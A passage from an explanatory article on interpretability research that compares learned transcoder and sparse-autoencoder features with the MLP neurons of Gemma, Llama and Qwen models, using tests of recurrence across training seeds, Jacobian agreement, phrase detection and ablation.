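More than 90 percent of the neuron features recur in the smallest and largest dictionaries. Very few of the other features do, only about 1 percent in the largest dictionary. A dictionary about 30 times larger has only slightly more than twice as many recurring features.

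Slightly fewer than half of the largest dictionary's 22,000 recurring features are neuron features, and some poles have more than one copy. The transcoder has therefore not rediscovered the neurons one by one, even though the layer has a similar number of poles (20,480). In the smaller dictionaries, most recurring features are neuron features, with a share as high as 78 percent.

JumpReLU transcoders are an important exception, because they make up most of the public transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's survey. One with 262,000 features had 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 recurring ones, so at least 54,000 features recurred without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain these features.

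But recurrence doesn't prove that those 54,000 features belong to the model. Both transcoders learned from the same text, so they could have picked up the same regularities in it even if the MLP doesn't compute anything specific to them.

### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of a transcoder learning a feature that reflects the training data but not the layer's computation. The layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately. A transcoder normally recovered the units that do this, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. But when a single vector, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature for that vector. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one active feature can replace three.

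The output alone can't reveal the problem, but the layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives at one token, can. Suppose the memorised feature adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, both the real layer and this feature output $(1,1,1)$. Their Jacobians for those three positions are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{feature}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

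Changing just one input would affect the transcoder differently from the real layer, because each transcoder output depends on all three inputs, while each output of the real layer depends only on its own input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's, treating each matrix as a long list of numbers. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features, so they could also score subsets of the features. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, all the features together scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone. The other features alone scored about 0.05. Transcoders for the 12B and 27B models gave similar results, except in the last few layers. An equal number of the layer's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder.

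By this measure, nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer comes from features that copy neurons. This result is for JumpReLU transcoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. The seed results that most favour neurons came from TopK transcoders, so the two findings support each other less directly than if they came from the same dictionaries.

### What learned features do better

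Transcoders reproduce an MLP's output more accurately than a few strong neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gave a larger squared error than always predicting the layer's average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The corrected layer outputs were still less accurate than the transcoders', but they brought the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did. The researchers infer that some of what transcoders capture has no effect on the model's behaviour.

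This comparison favours neurons because the researchers trained the corrections partly to match the original predictions, but used the public transcoders unchanged. For Gemma 3 4B, each correction has about 6.6 million adjustable weights. Transcoders with the same kind of correction might do better too. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders already accounted for more of the prediction than neurons did.

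Learned features also stay clearer than neurons at weaker activations. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten texts for each of two units and had to decide which unit another text belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with features when all the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range.

Neurons were better than learned features at detecting properties. Across 113 tasks, such as recognising toxic text or a programming language, the best single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.843 for the best transcoder feature. (An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.) Neurons scored higher on 79 tasks, lower on 15 and the same on 19. They also scored higher in all nine comparisons between a model's neurons and a dictionary of learned features. The classifiers could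 use the neurons' weak activations, which Ye and colleagues found informative, so the result doesn't show that a label based on strong activations would work as well.

#### Two-word phrases

Learned features showed their clearest advantage on phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 word pairs that occur together unusually often. For each pair, they searched the first six layers for the single unit that best distinguished the phrase from either word without the other, then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of pairs when the unit was a transcoder feature, and for none when it was a neuron.

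Neurons still carry the information. In the first layer, the best neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, the best feature had 0.988, and eight neurons together had 0.991. The transcoder combines a signal spread across several neurons into a single feature, as expected if the phrases are in superposition.

But frequent phrases could also lead a transcoder to memorise, as one did in Olah's example. The results vary a lot with training. In Qwen3 4B, features from an ordinary TopK transcoder fired most strongly on the right phrase in only 2.6 percent of cases, compared with 21.7 percent for a version trained to work at several dictionary sizes. We could test whether the model uses a "social security" feature by removing the feature's direction from the real MLP's output and checking whether predictions get worse after that phrase but not after other phrases with "security".

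More neurons may reduce this advantage. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the selected neuron in the routed experts fired most strongly on the right phrase 20.1 percent of the time.

#### Three neurons and the word "red"

A late layer of Gemma 3 4B gives an example of features that combine neurons. When prompted to translate the Russian word "красное", the model predicts "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word, but none of them means "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to many colours, and the third to tokens that resemble "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

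In a TopK transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found two features that fired most strongly only on "red" and weren't neuron features. They could largely rebuild each feature's output direction from four neurons. For the first feature, the neuron for "red" and "transparent" alone gave a cosine similarity of 0.73, and adding three others, including the colour neuron, raised it to 0.85. The feature also picked out a group of that neuron's strong activations that was separate from those for transparency.

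This is good evidence that a dictionary can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons, but weaker evidence that "red" is a unit in the model. The Gemma Scope transcoder for the same model produced no separate "red" feature in this prompt's graph, only features that matched the three neurons. The later layers might combine the three signals without anything in layer 22 representing "red" alone.

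### What failing both tests means

Most non-neuron features in a TopK transcoder don't recur, and in the Gemma Scope transcoders such features add little to the match with the Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain to what extent the original model represents the phrase and "red" features, but they don't conclude that the model makes no use of what non-neuron features represent.

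Training can fail to recover units that are known to exist. Researchers trained a second MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, using the same design and the same number of neurons. The copy explained 97.7 percent of the variance in the original's output, but only 72.6 percent of the original neurons had a close match in it. When the copy had half as many neurons, only 28.2 percent had a close match. One of the original neurons responded to opening brackets. In a copy a quarter of the original size, no neuron matched it, and neurons for dashes, commas and digits together approximated its effect.

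*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. The features they recovered were mainly the most common ones. If real models also have many rare features, a dictionary could miss most of them, and training with a different seed could produce different approximations.

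Another reason for caution is that the number of features that resemble neurons depends partly on the starting weights. In TopK transcoders, the input directions of non-neuron features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while unrelated directions would have a similarity close to 0. Such features will differ between seeds because each keeps part of a different random direction. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at neuron directions instead, the share with an input direction similar to a neuron's (cosine similarity above 0.5) rose from 11 to 92 percent, with little loss of accuracy. In their JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features that ever fired had moved far from their starting point.

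Good descriptions are not enough to show that such features are real. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of an SAE at random or nearly random values, and the description score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. A direction that training barely changed can still activate on a recognisable set of texts.

The Jacobian test is less affected by random starting points, but it puts functions shared between neurons at a disadvantage. Suppose $n$ equally active neurons carry out one function together, and their input and output directions are all perpendicular and equally long. A single feature could read the sum of their inputs and write the sum of their outputs. Even if that is exactly the function the model uses, the feature's similarity to the layer's Jacobian is only

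$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\times n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

For ten neurons this is 0.32, no better than a copy of one of them would score, while copies of all ten would score 1. Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian for a similar reason, and doesn't think a good transcoder should match it perfectly. In this simple case, a score of 0.05 would require a function spread over 400 neurons. A real layer does many other things at once, which would lower the score further, so features built from a few dozen neurons could still be genuine.

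The Jacobian also describes only small changes, so, like simple attribution, it can miss effects where SiLU is flat. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they didn't test whether the transcoder and the MLP respond similarly to larger interventions.

The researchers did remove features in one case, the layer of Llama 3.1 8B where 28 neurons add numbers. They found 87 transcoder features that write to the same subspace, 63 of them closely aligned with one of the neurons' output vectors. Removing the contributions of those 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 percent. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard these as by-products of training. Yet removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, so the 24 must carry some of the signal. A feature can apparently matter even if it isn't closely aligned with a neuron and removing it without the others has no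 noticeable effect.

Both tests also cover only one layer at a time. The six neurons that make Llama follow "an" with a vowel are each in a different layer, so a dictionary for one layer would capture only one of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski are more hopeful about finding functions shared across layers than about finding new ones within a layer. Their main results cover dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. In a mixture-of-experts layer with 131,584 neurons, a transcoder with about twice as many features matched only 25.6 percent of the neurons, and they advise against using transcoders of ordinary size for such models.

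### Learned features as parts of neurons

Many of the non-neuron features may reflect existing neurons rather than being new units or inventions. Across a typical dictionary for Gemma 3 4B, when a feature fires, the neuron closest to it is among the 128 most active poles in the layer about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent by chance. Close copies of neurons can't account for this alone, because most features in these dictionaries aren't neuron features.

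Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder that gave each neuron pole 16 features of its own, which could fire only when that pole was among the strongest. This restriction raised the unexplained share of the output's variance only from 19.5 to 22.1 percent. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance by dividing up the firings of individual neurons. Tigges and colleagues similarly divide these firings into modes, but they derive the modes from circuits rather than from training to reconstruct the output.

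Dividing a neuron's firings into groups doesn't necessarily require a transcoder. A language model could tell apart groups of texts that activated the same neuron 93.7 percent of the time when a transcoder had made the groups, and 93.3 percent of the time when K-means had sorted the texts by which other neurons were active.
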